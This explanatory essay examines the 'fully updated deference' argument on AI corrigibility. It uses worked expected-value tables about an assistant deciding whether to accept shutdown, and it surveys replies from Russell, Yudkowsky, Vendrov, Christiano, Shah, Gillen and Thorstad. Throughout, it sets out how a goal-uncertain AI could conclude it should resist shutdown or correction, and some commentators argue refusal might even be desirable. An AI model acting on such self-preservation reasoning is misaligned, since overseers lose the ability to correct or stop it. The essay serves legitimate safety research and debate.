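In the example, an agent assigns a probability of one third to each of three value hypotheses, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No outcome is nearly ideal under all three. The agent believes that people know which hypothesis is right and would pursue it fairly well if left alone.

Suppose the hypotheses are that the department values the number of its papers, their depth, or the training of students. The assistant has come to favour the first hypothesis, U₁, and is producing short papers when it sees the head walk towards the off switch. It thinks she wouldn't do this if U₁ were correct, so it drops U₁ and assigns a probability of 50% to each of the others. The table gives illustrative values, where 1 is the most the assistant could achieve under the correct hypothesis.

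| Option | If depth is right | If training is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue depth alone | 1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Pursue training alone | −0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shut down | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn more, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If learning more were not an option, the assistant would choose shutdown. The staff would achieve less than an assistant that knew the goal, but they do know the goal. In general, the agent prefers shutdown to a compromise c when

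0.5 × U₂(c) + 0.5 × U₃(c) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃),

where v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were right. This fails if a compromise is easy. An agent torn between paperclips and staples would probably do better by making half of each than by leaving matters to people. It holds more easily when there are many dissimilar hypotheses. With 100 equally probable goals that have nothing in common, pursuing one at random is worth 0.01 on average, so the agent would accept shutdown even if people could achieve only 2% of what it could.

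Learning first changes the result because the assistant gains the knowledge that made the staff worth deferring to. The figure of 0.95 fits an investigation that has an 11 in 12 chance of revealing the right goal and otherwise leaves the assistant with the compromise. Learning first would beat shutdown as long as that chance was above one half.

One reader of the article pointed out that people wouldn't have to manage alone after a shutdown, since they could repair the assistant and restart it. If a repaired assistant would achieve the full value of 1, shutting down is better than learning first when the repair has more than a 5/6 chance of succeeding. But to prefer shutdown, the assistant has to believe that people would repair it better than it can correct itself.

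### Why an unlearnable goal doesn't help

Arbital explains why designers can't keep the assistant from expecting more than the 0.4 from a compromise by making the goal impossible to learn. Shutdown is worth 0.7 under both hypotheses only because the staff would act differently under each, such as starting long projects if they value depth and running seminars if they value training. The assistant can learn which hypothesis is right by seeing what they do.

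Suppose instead that the staff would behave the same way whichever hypothesis was right. Watching them would reveal nothing about which one was. But the assistant could copy their behaviour, so if that behaviour is worth 0.7 under both hypotheses, the assistant's best compromise would be worth at least 0.7. Deferring would gain nothing unless the staff could do something the assistant couldn't.

The uncertainty might also be unrelated to anything people do. The assistant would then have no reason to expect the staff to choose better than it would. After learning whatever it could, it would maximise the averaged utility as if that were its fixed goal.

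The head may not yet know what she values, and may need to run the department for years to find out. The assistant could then leave her in charge and watch, but it would still have a reason to keep her away from the switch.

### Acting now on a later view

An assistant that has only begun to learn doesn't know whether it will end up pursuing depth or training, and a Bayesian agent can't predict which way its probabilities will move on average. But it can predict that it will want to be running in either case. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent will resist shutdown now if it would resist after seeing all the evidence. It need not otherwise behave like an agent with a fixed goal, since it still has reason to ask questions and avoid drastic actions until it has learned more.

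The same reasoning applies if designers find an error in the assistant's prior or observation model and want to correct it. The correction would lead the assistant to a different final view, and the assistant, using its present model, would judge actions based on that view to be worse. It therefore has the same reason to resist the correction as an agent with a fixed goal has to resist a new goal.

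Arbital lists some cases in which a difference between the agent's goal and people's values may not lead to conflict. For example, the agent may have a limited task that leaves most of the world alone, or it may stand to lose more than it would gain by fighting people.

### Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2022) sets out the dispute, with replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. CHAI is the research centre Russell founded at Berkeley. Alexander imagines an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure which colour they like. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, hears "red", and carries on. The AI is uncertain about what people want and learns from them, but every hypothesis it considers includes the mistaken assumption that they want a universe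 full of paperclips.

Russell objected that this AI could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except paperclips in three colours. He added that a prior could leave out the true utility function and still be good enough. If the prior included a utility function that gave people 99.9% of the achievable value, they would probably still be far better off than if they relied on their own efforts.

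Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone can now state would end with an average goal far from human values, and that maximising that goal would destroy everything people value. Alexander concluded that the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

Alexander also wrote that the same argument applies if the AI's goal differs from human values by only 1% or 0.1%. The AI might still refuse to shut down, but the harm would depend on what the percentage measured. Losing 0.1% of the achievable value is minor, but optimizing a utility function that gets 999 out of 1,000 features right may lose all of it if the remaining feature is necessary, as in Armstrong's budget model with the minimum.

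Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the plan of staying on and observing. If the plan is certain to be harmless, he saw no problem with it. If it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it, so it should let them decide.

In the table, however, learning first is worth 0.25 more than shutdown under both hypotheses. Deferring to the head therefore gains nothing, and it does harm if she might press the switch by mistake. Suppose the assistant also gives a 10% probability to a hypothesis under which staying on is worth 0 and shutdown is worth 0.7. Deferring then gains 0.07 if the head never errs, and it still gains something if she errs less than about 24% of the time. Russell's argument holds only if a hypothesis like this keeps some probability after the assistant has finished learning.

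Another disagreement was about whether learning values merely moves the problem up a level, because someone still has to program the rules for inferring them. Russell compared programming those rules to writing an algorithm for the square root of a trillion-digit number, which is much easier than guessing the answer. Nobody, he argued, would dismiss that algorithm as moving the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agreed that a good learning rule would be progress towards an AI that needs no correction, but denied that it would be progress towards one that accepts correction.

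### Whether refusing shutdown is a mistake

Ivan Vendrov replied in 2022 that the argument's example gives the true human utility a probability of zero, which every defender of the approach would want to avoid. If the true utility is one of the three hypotheses, the AI refuses to shut down because it expects to serve human values better than people would. If its beliefs are accurate, switching it off would leave people worse off by their own standards.

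Vendrov therefore thought that the real problems were misspecification and the pressure on developers to choose powerful systems over ones with accurate beliefs. Vendrov claimed only that fully updated deference was not a strong argument against the uncertainty approach, not that the approach would work.

Vendrov's reply depends heavily on the agent's beliefs being accurate, because giving the truth a positive prior is not enough. The assistant that didn't know about the busy head's habit gave the right hypothesis a fair prior and still became practically certain of the wrong one. Vendrov suggested that a suitable prior was easy to describe in the abstract, since it could include every possible program. A reader asked how an agent with that prior would update. A list of programs doesn't specify how probable a piece of evidence is under each one, so designers would still need an observation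 model.

Paul Christiano responded that many researchers don't expect anyone to write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer even with unlimited data. They want AI systems that accept correction because this might make such a procedure unnecessary. Christiano considers fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty about the goal doesn't remove the need for one. His easy goal inference problem is an attempt to isolate what makes such a procedure hard to find.

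Christiano also described Russell's position after a discussion with him. Russell accepted that the problem might be hard in the limit, but hoped that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that people would always have a model of human values good enough for the AI systems of the day to act on. Christiano found this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI systems did much of the cognitive science.

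This hope also requires that people can install each improved observation model. If an assistant already in use resists such changes, better science will help only with new assistants, unless the old one already treats scientific findings as evidence about values.

In a comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, Rohin Shah, who led the work on inferring preferences from the state of the world, agreed that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is something left to learn, but didn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection. Shah has argued elsewhere that an AI that refuses to be switched off may be what people want, just as loving parents would not kill themselves because a toddler in a tantrum wished them dead.

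An AI with correct hypotheses and a correct observation model would also take great care to learn the right goal. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them on one question would use a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the remaining years.

Shah was more worried that a slightly wrong observation model might lead to disaster, though there is ample evidence that people don't want to be murdered. Christiano likewise thought it very unlikely that realistic uncertainty about what humans want would lead an AI to kill everyone. These points count against Yudkowsky's claim that every rule anyone can state ends in disaster. They are strongest for an AI that learns from what people say as well as what they do, because a Boltzmann model of behaviour alone may be a poor guide to how people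 rank distant futures.

### The right values, or confidence in the wrong ones

After watching the busy head make 100 choices, one of the two assistants is rightly sure that she values depth, and the other is wrongly sure that she values quantity. If each refuses to shut down because it is sure it knows what she wants, she can't tell from the refusal which assistant she has.

Suppose her department gets 0.95 from an assistant that is right and refuses to shut down, −10 from one that is wrong and refuses, and 0.7 if the assistant is off. She should prefer it off unless she is at least 97.7% sure that it is right. If a wrong assistant left the department with 0 instead of −10, she would need to be only 74% sure. An assistant that obeys her would be best, as long as she can tell when it is wrong, because she would get 0.95 when it is right and 0.7 when it isn't.

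To defend an AI that refuses, its designers would have to show that their prior and observation model lead to a final view that serves people better than they would serve themselves. Vendrov's reply explains why this would be enough but doesn't supply such a prior or model.

Critics have to show that the AI's final view of human values would be seriously wrong, not just that the AI would act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't identify values without further assumptions, so an AI could become confident in the wrong values. Their proof doesn't show that every set of assumptions people might write down leads to disaster. Yudkowsky predicts that they all would, but the argument about deference doesn't prove it.

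### Can strong evidence always reopen the question?

In December 2025, Jeremy Gillen argued in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that developers can't make an AI reliably correctable just by fixing the problems they see in tests. In the comments, one reader described an agent that treats people's corrections as evidence about what they want. Gillen objected that such an agent stops being correctable after some number of updates, and that correctability is meant to survive the designers' mistakes. The reader replied that Bayesian agents never stop being correctable, because enough contrary evidence will always lower a high probability. The reader added that about 30 bits of such evidence, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion coincidence, should make a good reasoner look for new hypotheses.

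Gillen replied that this missed the point and referred the reader to the argument about fully updated deference. The reader knew the argument and rejected it, but accepted that the agent would eventually treat people only as a source of data. In the reader's view, asking for more means asking a rational agent to let people change its mind forever, even when they are clearly confused.

Reopening a settled question can be hard. The assistant that is wrongly certain about number holds odds of 2 × 10²⁴ to 1, or about 81 bits, in favor of its mistaken view. Under its model, each long project the head chooses provides only 1.4 bits of evidence against that view, so she would have to choose 21 in a row to supply 30 bits, and 56 to bring the odds back to even. Looking for new hypotheses might work sooner, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine when to look or how much probability to give to what the agent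 finds.

Bayes' rule implies only that the changes in an agent's probability average zero. It does not support the reader's other statement, that a high probability is as likely to fall next as to rise. For example, an agent that is 99% confident may have a 99% chance of becoming certain that it is right and a 1% chance of learning that it is wrong.

### A shutdown request as a warning

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an AI that cares about human preferences should comply with a request to shut down, because the request is evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic. Thorstad grants that an AI may not always do what people want, but thinks critics need a separate argument that it would be badly confused about people's preferences, or indifferent to them, after an emphatic warning.

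The table gives this argument some support. If carrying on is worth 0.95 when all goes well and −10 in a catastrophe, the assistant should shut down when the request leaves the probability of catastrophe above about 2.3%, which a credible warning could easily do.

However, this has to be the probability that remains after the assistant has changed its plans in response to the warning. In Yudkowsky's example, the assistant dropped number because it had already treated the head's approach as evidence. Arbital asks why it wouldn't then carry on with its revised beliefs. Thorstad does not discuss fully updated deference by name. The reply works only if the assistant thinks its revised plan may still be catastrophic.

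The head may also know a fact that the assistant doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly could choose a plan that the person knows to be disastrous. The assistant therefore has good reason to obey the head when there is no time for her to explain, but if there is time, it could ask for the fact and then decide for itself.

Thorstad suggests that an AI might also comply because it cares about respecting requests for their own sake. This reason could remain however much the AI learns, but it doesn't come from uncertainty about the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) likewise aims for goals that people can update through proper channels, and treats shutdown as one such update.

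### A doubt that learning does not remove

For an agent to keep deferring out of uncertainty, designers would need it to think that its own reasoning may be flawed in a way that more evidence won't reveal to it. Suppose the assistant gives a 1% probability to having such a flaw, and carrying on would be worth −10 if it did. It believes that people would ask it to shut down 90% of the time if it had the flaw, and 1% of the time if it didn't.

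If nobody asks, the probability of the flaw falls to about 0.1%. Carrying on is then worth about 0.94, so the assistant keeps working. If someone does ask, the probability rises to about 48%, carrying on is worth about −4.3, and the assistant shuts down. It also has no reason to disable the switch in advance, because doing so would lower its expected value from about 0.93 to 0.84.

This works only if the assistant believes that it can't check for the flaw by itself, perhaps because the flaw would distort the check too. Otherwise it could avoid shutdown, investigate and carry on. Gillen grants that it is easy to build a toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs. Doing the same in a realistic reasoner would be impressive, because the reasoner must stay unsure about parts of its own thinking while becoming confident about many other things.

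Yudkowsky compares the belief such an agent needs to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. The agent would similarly have to believe that any conclusion it reaches about its goal, except that it should shut down, will be wrong, even after accounting for this belief. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the traveller's problem, but Arbital leaves open whether any can be adapted to make an AI accept shutdown.
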